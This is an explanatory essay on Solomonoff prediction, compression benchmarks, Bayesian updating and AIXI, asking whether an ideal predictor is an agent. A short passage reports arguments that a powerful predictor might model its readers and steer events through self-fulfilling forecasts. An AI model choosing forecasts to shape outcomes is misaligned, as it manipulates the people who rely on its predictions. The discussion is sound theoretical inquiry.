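# Is a Solomonoff predictor an agent or only a very large compressor?

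## What is a Solomonoff predictor, and what is the disagreement about?

A Solomonoff predictor is an ideal method for forecasting the next item in a stream of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions for the next item, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed the method in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists study it because it provably learns any pattern that a computer could generate. Some treat it as the standard for judging practical methods of learning from data.

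People disagree about whether such a predictor is also an agent, something that acts to bring about results. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly what the predictor computes, so the mathematics comes first.

### Sequences, machines and short programs

The data come as a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Before each bit arrives, the forecaster gives the probabilities that it will be 0 or 1. This setup covers many kinds of data, since text, photographs and weather records can all be written in binary. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that other kinds of learning, such as sorting objects into classes or fitting a curve, can also be reduced to sequence prediction.

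Suppose the string so far is 00000000. Most people would bet on another 0, even though "always 0" and "eight 0s, then 1s forever" fit the data equally well, as do infinitely many other rules. A forecaster therefore needs some preference among rules before it starts. Solomonoff proposed preferring rules that take few bits to write as a computer program.

Making that exact requires a universal machine. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer that has a finite table of instructions and a tape of unlimited length for reading and writing. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other when its input includes a coded description of that other machine. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Once we pick a particular universal machine, U, a program is a string of bits on U's input tape, and its length is the number of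 bits.

Program length matches much of what people mean by simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. The two numbers are equally long when written out, but a short loop can print the 9s, while any program for the random digits has to contain them. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea in the 1960s independently of Solomonoff.

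### The universal prior

A Solomonoff predictor gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(-L), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The starting distribution as a whole therefore has a simple reading: put random coin tosses on the input tape of a universal machine, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with a given string x. That probability is the universal prior, M:

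M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would stop producing x if they lost any bits from the end. Otherwise it would count the same program again for every string of junk bits that could follow it.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weight 2^(-L) for a program of L bits without assuming that shorter programs are better. They treat all tapes of some very large length N as equally likely. A program that needs only L bits ignores everything after them, so 2^(N-L) of the 2^N tapes behave identically, which is a share of 2^(-L). Shorter programs get more weight because more tapes begin with them.

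The probability that bit b comes next is M(xb)/M(x), the weight of the programs that output x and then b, divided by the weight of all the programs that output x. This is an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a weight. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Here each hypothesis is a program with a fixed output, so the probability is always 1 or 0, and updating removes the programs that got the last bit wrong.

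For example, suppose a toy machine has only three working programs. The tape 00 makes it print 0000... forever, 010 makes it print 0101..., and 011 makes it print 0011.... A tape that starts with 1 makes it print nothing.

| Output | Length | Starting weight | Share after "0" | Share after "00" | Share after "001" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000... | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0101... | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
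| 0011... | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

After a first 0, all three programs remain, with a total weight of 1/2. Two of them, with a combined weight of 3/8, continue with another 0, so the forecast for a second 0 is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4. A second 0 would eliminate 0101... and leave a total weight of 3/8. The weight of 0000... is 1/4, so the forecast for a third 0 would be 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3.

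Half the possible tapes for this machine start with 1 and print nothing, so M assigns probability 1/2 to a first bit of 0 and zero to a first bit of 1, leaving the other 1/2 unassigned. Probability also goes missing on universal machines, because many programs stop printing or never start. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes how to repair this by either rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one or treating the missing probability as the probability that the data end there.

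The programs contain no chance, but they can model a noisy world because the coin tosses on the tape supply the randomness. One short program copies the rest of the tape to the output. It outputs a particular string of n bits only if those bits come next on the tape, so it contributes its own weight times 2^(-n), where 2^(-n) is the probability that a fair coin produces that string. Other programs use the tosses to simulate biased coins and more elaborate random processes. M can therefore also be written, up to a constant factor, as a weighted average over random sources, in which a source of complexity K has weight 2^(-K).

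### The convergence guarantee

The main theorem in the predictor's favour limits its total error. The simplest case is a source that involves no chance and that some program could generate. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. Summed over all time, these errors never exceed K times ln 2, or about 0.69 K, where K is the complexity of the source. Since the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge on the right answer.

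The toy machine shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose the true source is 0011..., which has a 3-bit program. The forecasts for its bits are 1/2, 3/4, 1/3, and then 1 for every later bit. The shortfalls are 1/2, 1/4 and 2/3, about 1.42 in total, against a ceiling of 2.08. The first three forecasts multiply to 1/8, the starting weight of the true program. This product is M's probability for the string, which can never drop below the weight of a program that outputs it, so the predictor can give a low probability to the bit that comes next only a limited number of times.

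Solomonoff proved a similar result for a random source in 1978. The expected total of the squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities is at most K ln 2 plus a constant. A related bound holds for any source. For any forecasting method that a computer can run, M assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the method assigns them. The fraction depends on the method, not on the data.

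The ceiling on total error covers the whole run, so it can be far higher than the error that remains later on. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image that takes about a million bits to describe and repeats forever. Before any data arrive, the ceiling is in the hundreds of thousands. After the image has appeared once, "copy that again" is a very short description of everything to come, and the predictor will make few further errors.

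Rival programs never lose all their weight, which has a strange effect on small probabilities. After n 1s in a row, M still gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(-K(n)). Both probabilities are negligible, but M considers a 0 more likely after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because "switch after a million" is a shorter program than "switch after 982,093".

These error ceilings all assume that a program could generate the source. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption because every physical system they know of follows computable rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that it is still an assumption and is hard to assess.

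### Why nobody can run it

No computer, however large, can compute M exactly. Computing M(x) requires finding out which programs will ever print x, and a program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything might print x on the next step or run forever without printing it. Turing showed that no general procedure can tell which. Perfect chess is out of reach for a different reason, which is that the tree of possible games is too big to search. That tree is finite, so a large enough computer could search all of it.

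One can still cut the calculation short. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the user gjm describes a version that tries all programs of up to N bits for up to N steps each, keeps the ones that match the data, and weights them by length. As N increases, the answer approaches the correct one, but nobody can tell how close it is. If the program for 0011... on the toy machine takes a billion steps to print its second bit, then while N is below a billion, the shortened calculation finds only one program that matches "00" and gives another 0 a probability of 1. Once N reaches a billion, the calculation includes the slow program and the probability falls to 2/3.

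Hilary Putnam published a neater argument in 1963, which shows that no computable forecaster can learn every computable pattern. For any forecaster that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by working out its forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, since it can run the forecaster, but the forecaster never beats a coin toss on it. M does learn every computable pattern, so it can't be computable.

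### Doubts about M as a universal standard

Solomonoff thought that M could serve as a "gold standard" despite all this, but philosophers have been harder to convince. The most familiar objection is that M depends on the choice of U. If another toy machine has a 2-bit program for 0011... and a 3-bit program for 0000..., the probability of another 0 after "00" falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Defenders reply that different choices of U lead to the same forecasts in the long run. To the separate objection that M is incomputable, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations may not converge with one another. By Putnam's construction, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may do this for different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that their forecasts will ever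 come to agree.

Sterkenburg goes further and concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He notes that for any working method, somebody could pick a U and a cut-off that make it count as an approximation to M, so the advice "approximate M" has very little content. He is also not persuaded that the preference for short programs explains M's success, because the convergence proof only requires M to give every hypothesis some weight.

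These seem to be strong objections to M as the ideal of good reasoning. They matter less for the question of agency, because M is a definite mathematical object once U is fixed, and we can still ask whether a system that computed it would be an agent. But they are a reason for caution in applying conclusions about the ideal to systems we can build. The convergence guarantee does not hold for those systems, and even if the ideal has no goals, a system we can build might have them.

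### The disagreement

An agent here means a system that selects its outputs for their expected consequences, and to want something is to be disposed to select outputs because they bring it about. A Solomonoff predictor, as described so far, does not look much like an agent. It runs programs, discards those that don't match the data, and divides one sum by another. It never compares what would happen if it announced 2/3 with what would happen if it announced 1/3. It has no reward and no utility function. Many people conclude that it is only a compression algorithm, since forecasting data well and encoding them briefly are nearly the same task.

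Since about 2012, though, some writers on AI safety have held that a powerful enough predictor would pursue goals. They granted that, in theory, a predictor only applies Bayes' rule on an enormous scale and doesn't even search over its possible outputs. But they argued that a predictor with enough data about the real world would have to model itself and the people reading its answers, and that it would then favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

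Other participants in the same discussions immediately rejected this. Some saw nothing in the algorithm that would favour correct forecasts over incorrect ones, since it handles both by the same rule. Others thought the loop between forecast and world showed only that the design was unfinished. In their view, someone has to add a rule for cases where the right forecast depends on the forecast itself, and that rule needn't be "pick whatever scores best". The same split appears in later exchanges, where one side insists that a program for predicting its input has no wants or needs. Some people in those exchanges also confuse the predictor with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which adds rewards and a choice of actions to a predictor of this kind.

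Agency might come in at three or more places, and an answer about one settles little about the others. The most obvious place is the hypotheses. M sums over every program, and some programs simulate creatures that weigh options and choose. If the data are the moves of a strong chess player, the shortest program that reproduces them may well contain a search for good moves. The predictor would then contain agent-like computation, which compares options by their results and picks among them, whether or not the predictor as a whole counts as an agent.

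Limited computing power raises a different problem. The ideal predictor runs every program, but a real one has to select which programs to run and for how long. One sensible way to do this is to estimate how useful each computation would be. That begins to look like planning, even if the plans concern only the predictor's own calculations.

A forecast can also change what it describes, as when a public forecast of a bank run starts one. The convergence guarantee does not hold in general here, because a listener who always did whatever M gave the lower probability would be carrying out Putnam's construction against M, and no program could generate the resulting data. If listeners don't try to make the forecast wrong, there may be a forecast that stays correct after everyone has heard it, or several such forecasts with very different consequences. Whether the predictor then steers events depends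 on how it arrives at one of them.

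## In what sense are prediction and compression the same task?

The claim that a Solomonoff predictor is only a compression algorithm starts from a solid mathematical result. Any method of forecasting data can be used to compress it, and vice versa. The better the forecasts, the shorter the compressed file. The compression is lossless, so the receiver recovers the original data exactly, as with a zip file.

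### From forecasts to short files

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely data and long codes to unlikely data. Morse code does this crudely by using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 that an event with probability p should ideally take -log2 p bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits, and an event that is certain takes none.

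The same quantity, -log2 p, is a standard penalty for forecasters called log loss. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so their logarithms add. The total log loss is therefore -log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence, which is also the length in bits of the ideal compressed file.

Most of these ideal code lengths are not whole numbers of bits. An event with probability 0.99 should take about 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. A hundred such events should take about 1.5 bits in total, but a code with a separate codeword for each event would use at least 100 bits. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, solves this problem by encoding the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1.

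The coder starts with the interval [0,1). At each step it splits the current interval among the possible symbols in proportion to their forecast probabilities, then keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that came next. Likely symbols shrink the interval only a little. The finished file contains just enough binary digits to identify the last interval.

Take the toy machine with three programs, which print 0000..., 0101... and 0011.... If we rescale its forecasts to add up to one, the first bit is certain to be 0. Encoding the string "000" then goes like this:

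| Bit | Forecast for 0 | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [0, 1) |
| 0 | 3/4 | [0, 0.75) |
| 0 | 2/3 | [0, 0.5) |

The final width, 1/2, is the product of the three forecasts, so the ideal length is 1 bit. The file is just "0", because in binary every number from 0 up to but not including 0.5 starts with a 0 after the point.

The receiver runs the same forecaster and repeats the same splits. The file places the number in [0,0.5). The first bit of the data had to be 0. At the second step, the forecaster gives [0,0.75) to 0 and [0.75,1) to 1, so the second bit must also be 0. At the third, the dividing line is at 0.5 and the number is below it, so the third bit is 0 too. By then only one program is left and every later 0 has probability 1, so the interval stops shrinking. The same single bit encodes a million 0s if the receiver knows how many to print.

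The other two sequences need longer codewords. "001" ends in the interval [0.5,0.75), which the bits "10" identify, and "01" ends in [0.75,1), which the bits "11" identify. Each codeword is one bit shorter than the program for the same sequence, because all three programs start with a 0 and rescaling the forecasts removed the need to encode that bit.

In this example the intervals happen to line up with binary fractions. Usually they don't, and the coder needs a few extra digits to specify a number inside the last interval. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the length as -log2 of the sequence's probability, rounded up, plus one bit. The overhead is therefore less than two bits in total, however long the file is. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic add a negligible amount.

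A bad forecaster produces a large file, and one that gives probability zero to something that then happens can't encode that event at all, because the interval has no width left. The receiver also needs the forecaster to read the file. If the receiver doesn't already have it, the sender has to supply it, which matters when the forecaster is a 140-gigabyte neural network.

### From short files to forecasts

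In the other direction, we start with a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. A codeword of L bits corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with it, which form an interval of width 2^(-L). Two intervals could overlap only if one codeword began with the other. Since none does, the widths add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality.

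The Kraft inequality lets us treat 2^(-L) as the probability of a codeword of length L. The toy codewords "0", "10" and "11" have lengths 1, 2 and 2, which give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These are the shares the Solomonoff predictor gave the three programs after seeing the first 0, so converting forecasts to codewords and back loses nothing. The inequality also explains why the weights 2^(-L) in the universal prior never add up to more than 1. Li and Teng (2026) use it this way in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*.

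Ordinary compression software can predict by the same rule. We append each candidate for the next symbol to the data so far, compress the result, and halve the candidate's probability for every bit it adds to the compressed file. If "e" adds 3 bits and "q" adds 9, then "e" is 64 times as likely as "q".

Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common compression program, to generate images. They gave it the left half of each row of a photograph and had it continue the row one pixel at a time. The results were very noisy, partly because gzip saves space by recognising long repeated strings, and looking only one byte ahead misses most of that saving. They also point out that good compression doesn't strictly guarantee good continuations, because small errors accumulate when a system builds on its own output. The equivalence between prediction and compression guarantees a forecaster's score on data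 that come from elsewhere, but we can conclude much less from it about what happens when the forecasts produce the data.

### The universal prior as a compressor

Taking logarithms turns M's guarantee against any computable rival, a fixed fraction of the rival's probability, into a number of bits. If the data come from a source of complexity K, then

-log2 M(data) ≤ -log2 (the source's own probability for the data) + K

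up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. In other words, M needs at most about K bits more than a code designed by someone who knew the source from the start.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The best possible code takes 0.469 bits per toss on average, or about 469,000 bits for a million tosses. If a program for this coin takes 300 bits, a code based on M uses at most about 300 bits more than the best code, whether there are a million tosses or a billion. Sterkenburg shows that limits of this kind hold for every individual sequence, even very atypical ones, and not only on average. Nobody can build this compressor, because M is incomputable.

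Sending the shortest program that outputs the data might seem to work just as well. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the choice between the two approaches to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, whose razor keeps only the simplest. M includes every theory that fits but gives the simpler ones more weight.

On the toy machine, the shortest program consistent with "00" outputs 0000.... A forecaster that relied only on that program would give another 0 a probability of 1, and its log loss would be infinite if a 1 came instead. The weighted average over both consistent programs gives the 1 a probability of 1/3, so the log loss would be only 1.6 bits. The average also gives a shorter code length for the data already seen. Before any rescaling, M("00") is 3/8, which corresponds to 1.4 bits, while the shortest program whose output starts with "00" is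 2 bits long.

The shortest program for x contributes one term to the sum that defines M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)). This means -log2 M(x) is at most K(x), up to an additive constant. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, notes that -log2 M(x) and K(x) are often close, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length.

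M does not equal 2^(-K), because K is usually defined over programs that print x and then stop, whereas M also counts programs that print x and continue. For a run of zeros, the short program "print 0 forever" keeps -log2 M below a fixed number of bits, however long the run is. A program that prints exactly 982,093 zeros and then stops has to contain that number, which takes about 20 bits. The gap between K and -log2 M can grow without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the length of x.

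*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses a variant, m, that removes this gap. m(x) is the probability that a machine fed with random bits prints exactly x and halts, and -log2 m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant. Another option is to keep M and let K also count programs that continue after printing x. This narrows the gap, but Péter Gács proved in 1983 that no constant bounds the remaining difference.

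Even a constant error in code length can be serious for a forecaster. Ten bits make no practical difference to the size of a one-gigabyte file. But the forecast for the next symbol depends on the difference between two code lengths, and a ten-bit error in that difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. So a method based on the shortest program could compress almost as well as M and still give quite different forecasts at particular moments. Bloem makes a similar point about any mixture that competes with its members. Such a mixture may give some symbols a far lower probability than the true source does, even though the expected total discrepancy is limited.

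### How well real predictors compress

Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, has funded a prize since 2006 for compressing Wikipedia. Entrants now compress a one-gigabyte extract, and their programs must run in under 50 hours with under 10 GB of memory. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, because otherwise an entrant could hide the text inside the program.

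In June 2026, the record on the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original one-gigabyte extract. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it with fx2-cmix, which they submitted in September 2024. The first winning entry for this extract, in 2021, was 115,352,938 bytes, so three years of work by several people had cut the total by about 4%. Programs that exceed the prize's limits can compress the extract slightly further, and some take days to unpack it.

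The programs that win the Hutter Prize for compression are predictors. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) places fx2-cmix in a family of programs in which an ensemble of neural networks predicts the text one bit at a time. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, notes that winning entries had been predicting the next token, a small chunk of text, since 2006, long before language models made that popular. The networks have to be tiny because their bytes count toward the size of the entry. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission from the same family, includes a network trained in advance whose parameters take up 23,002 bytes.

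Delétang and colleagues went to the other extreme in 2023. They attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and used it on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. For comparison they ran general-purpose compressors and the standard lossless formats for images (PNG) and audio (FLAC). These are the compressed sizes as percentages of the original:

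| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match its table of results. On either set of figures, Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, beat formats designed for images and audio. It saw only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it must have picked up the statistics of each patch or clip while compressing it. Arithmetic coding also helped. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains that FLAC's coding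 step assumes a distribution of one fixed type, whereas an arithmetic coder can use any distribution a model predicts.

By contrast, the small network compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech, because it repeatedly assigned high probability to wrong predictions.

In the last row, the "compressed" gigabyte is about 140 times as large as the original, because Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The saving over LZMA2 on text is 14.7% of the data, so the model would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text before the saving matched its own size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compares language models by how well they compress, acknowledges that the parameters should strictly count too but leaves them out.

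The last row's way of counting is debatable. Instead of sending the trained network, a sender could send the short program that trains it. Both sides would then start from the same untrained network and train it on the data as they went along, so the parameters would never need to be sent. Delétang and colleagues mention this method but didn't use it, because training a large model during both compression and decompression takes a lot of computation. This method is more like M, whose overhead is the length of a program. Counting the model's size affects whether it compresses well, but not how good its forecasts are.

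Neural networks have since become the strongest lossless compressors for text, images and video recorded from cars, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*.

### Do neural networks approximate M?

Good compression shows that a network forecasts well. Some researchers make the stronger claim that networks trained to forecast approximate a Solomonoff predictor. In their argument, each training sequence comes from a source picked at random, and the network isn't told which one. The forecasts with the lowest expected log loss are then those of a Bayesian who starts with the correct probabilities for the sources and updates them on the data so far. A network that reached this optimum would adapt to each new sequence without changing its parameters. If the sources were random programs, its forecasts would be those of M.

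In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks of several types to predict the output. Nobody can compute M's log loss on these outputs, so they used the length of each generating program, with its obviously useless instructions removed, as an upper bound. Every network had a loss below this bound, and larger networks did better than smaller ones.

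This was an achievement, because the networks never saw the programs. But the upper bound is loose, as the researchers say, because M sums over every program that produces the output. Its loss could be far below that of the one program that generated it.

Better evidence comes from a simpler family of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. An algorithm can compute the exact Bayesian average over all candidate sources in this family, and the largest networks matched it. But transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were trained on sequences of 256 symbols and failed on sequences of 1,024. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks are as universal as the ideal predictor.

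Bloem generated training data differently, by passing random characters through neural networks with random parameters and often feeding the output through further random networks. A transformer trained only on such data predicted six simple datasets it had never seen. It did better than chance on all six and beat a simple statistical model on some, and its results improved with scale. Bloem also proves that, for any given n, n + 2 rounds of this process give each output that a universal machine can print in n steps at least a fixed fraction of its proper probability. That fraction shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the proof doesn't extend to M itself.

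Language models train on human text rather than the artificial data used for these networks, and the case that they approximate M is weaker. In one informal test, OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models predicted the output of random programs without being trained to do so. They did far better than simple statistical models and almost as well as a network trained for the task, although that network had received only about a tenth of the usual training. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that language models approach M as they grow.

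Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that transformers approximate M better than any other existing method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. It argues that log loss only scores forecasts, and that what a model learns depends on the data people select, filter and repeat for it. It also argues that more computing power solves the same learning problem more accurately but does not add an average over programs. This seems right for models trained on text. It is less convincing for the models of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which were trained on data from random programs, because the best possible forecasts for that data were an average over programs.

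There is also direct evidence that language models fall short of the Bayesian ideal. A Bayesian's forecast should not drift in a predictable direction as more data arrive, because it should already account for any foreseeable change. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes tests that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. It attributes these violations to the gap between real training and perfect training.

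Li and Teng calculate how much a gap in log loss can affect prediction error. If a predictor's expected log loss, averaged over all sources according to their weights, is within η bits of the best possible, then its extra error, averaged the same way, is at most proportional to η. For a particular source of complexity K, however, the extra error can be on the order of η × 2^K. If η is 0.001 bits and K is 20, that is about 1,000.

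The proof takes a predictor and replaces its forecasts with coin tosses after an opening string to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability. The predictor's average performance barely changes, because that string almost never comes up. But if a source always begins with the string, the predictor makes every one of the bad forecasts.

Li and Teng's guarantee also requires the total gap to stay finite, and Putnam's construction rules this out for any computable predictor on endless data. The guarantee can therefore hold for a real network only up to some fixed length.

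### What the equivalence covers

An arithmetic coder uses only a predictor's probabilities, so two systems that always give the same probabilities will compress the same data to identical files, however they work internally. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) accordingly attributes compression performance almost entirely to the quality of the predictive distribution.

Suppose the data are the moves of a chess game. One system might compute probabilities for the next move by searching through possible continuations, as a chess program does, and another might look up the same probabilities in an impossibly large table. They would compress the game equally well. Calling either one a compressor is accurate, but it doesn't tell us whether the system compares moves by their results, which only the first does.

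We can infer even less from nearly equal compression because, according to Li and Teng's result, two systems can have almost the same average log loss and still give very different forecasts in rare situations.

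## Why would a system that only updates probabilities want nothing?

How well a predictor compresses data tells us little about how it works inside, so the case that a Solomonoff predictor wants nothing has to start from its procedure. The argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor's only output is a probability for the next bit. It takes no actions and receives no reward.
2. No step in its procedure works out what would happen if it announced one probability rather than another.
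3. Bayes' rule changes a program's weight only according to how well that program fitted the data so far.
4. To want something is to be disposed to select outputs because they bring it about. Nothing in the predictor does this, so nothing in it favours one future over another.

After the toy machine has printed "00", only 0000... and 0011... remain, and the predictor gives another 0 a probability of 2/3. It calculates this using only the two observed bits and the lengths of the programs. If someone had bet their house on a 1, the probability would still be 2/3. A predictor whose data included the bet might use it, but only as evidence about which bit comes next.

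The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the predictor takes no actions. Printing "2/3" can affect the world, because people who read it may act on it. A thermometer also affects what people do, such as when they put on coats because it reads minus ten, but it doesn't select its readings for their effects. The argument can therefore hold even if forecasts have effects, as long as the predictor never compares forecasts by those effects.

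A Solomonoff predictor calculates its probability by division and never compares possible announcements, but a system that did compare them could give the same output. If a forecaster believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 2/3, announcing 2/3 gives the lowest expected log loss. That loss is 0.92 bits, compared with 1 bit for announcing 1/2 and 1.21 bits for announcing 0.9. A score maximiser, which considers every possible announcement and picks the one with the best expected score, would therefore also print 2/3. It would be a modest agent, but in this example nobody could tell the two systems apart by their output. The difference in method starts to matter when the announcement can affect the next bit.

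### Right and wrong forecasts

Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, argued that question-answering systems would be either unsafe or as hard to make safe as an AI that acts freely on human values. He included systems without goals, such as predictors. A reader replied by pointing to Levin search, a computable relative of the Solomonoff predictor that divides its running time among many programs. The reader asked why such a system would want its predictions to be right any more than it would want them to be wrong, since it appears to treat both the same way.

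Updating removes programs that predicted wrongly, but it does not treat the system's own wrong forecasts differently from its right ones. After "00", the toy predictor leans towards 0. It removes 0011... if a 0 arrives and 0000... if a 1 arrives. The operation is the same in both cases, and no part of the procedure registers that the 1 went against the forecast.

The predictor does calculate something like a score. Its total log loss so far is -log2 M(x), and M(x) appears in the formula for every forecast. But the predictor uses M(x) only to divide the weights for 0 and 1, both by the same number, so a bad score can't shift the forecast towards either bit or towards whatever would improve the score.

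Others in these discussions have replied that every learning algorithm has a utility function, because every one maximises or minimises something. A support vector machine, a standard tool for sorting data into two classes, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This is a search for the best option, and some versions even plan the order of their steps. However, the search compares boundaries by how well they fit a fixed set of points, and moving the boundary doesn't move the points. Calling the width of the gap a utility function stretches the term to cover any calculation with a best answer. The ideal Solomonoff predictor doesn't even search for a best answer, since it adds up all the programs that fit the data.

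The symmetry objection therefore seems right about the ideal predictor. It is less clearly right about Levin search, because a system with limited time needs a rule for allocating it, and that rule might favour some results over others.

### What turns a forecaster into an agent

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) separates predicting from deciding. A weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses also depends on how much we mind getting wet, which isn't in the forecast. We have to supply that ourselves, as a reward or loss for each outcome.

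Suppose that after "00" someone can bet on the next bit. A correct bet on 0 pays 1, a correct bet on 1 pays 3, and a wrong bet pays nothing. The bettor multiplies each payoff by the probability the predictor gives that bit, and makes the bet with the larger result.

| Payoffs | Forecast for 0 | Expected from betting on 0 | Expected from betting on 1 | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct 0, 3 for a correct 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
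| 3 for a correct 0, 1 for a correct 1 | 2/3 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the first row, the bettor bets on 1 even though 0 is twice as likely. Swapping the payoffs reverses the bet but does not change the forecast, so the bet cannot be predicted from the forecast alone.

The bettor is an agent in the sense used here because it selects its output for the expected consequences. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the general rule. For each available action, the agent multiplies the loss under each possible next symbol by that symbol's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the smallest total. M can supply the probabilities, but the losses and the instruction to choose the smallest total must come from elsewhere.

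In the same paper, Sunehag and Hutter also derive Solomonoff's method from requirements on an agent's behaviour, which seems to point the other way. The agent guesses which program is producing the data, and its reward depends on its guess and on the truth. Its attitude to bets must be consistent. For example, if it would accept each of two bets, it must accept both together, and it must never turn down a sure gain. They prove that such an agent must behave as if it gave each program a probability. If its first choice can depend only on the programs' lengths and the rewards, and it sticks to its plans as the data come in, the result is a Solomonoff predictor.

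The proof shows that a consistent bettor needs these probabilities, but a system can calculate them without ever placing a bet, so the proof doesn't show that the predictor is an agent. Its conditions apply to bets with all sorts of payoffs, and consistent bettors with quite different aims would have the same probabilities.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the bettor's rule to a whole lifetime of decisions. AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn k, AIXI performs an action aₖ, and the environment sends back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Rewards can be rare. In chess, AIXI might receive 1 for a win, -1 for a loss, and 0 on every other turn. The last turn is number m. The formula for the next action is:

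aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(-length(q))

The brackets after each "max" or Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that produces the whole series of observations and rewards, o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, when given the actions a₁…aₘ as input.

| Part of the formula | What it does | Does a Solomonoff predictor have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Σ(q) 2^(-length(q)) | Adds the weights of all programs that fit | Yes, but its programs take no actions as input |
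| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | Adds up the rewards still to come | No |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) … Σ(oₘrₘ) | Averages that total over everything the environment might send back | No |
| max(aₘ) and the other inner maxima | Assume the best available action on each later turn | No |
| arg max(aₖ) | Returns the action that leads to the highest average | No |

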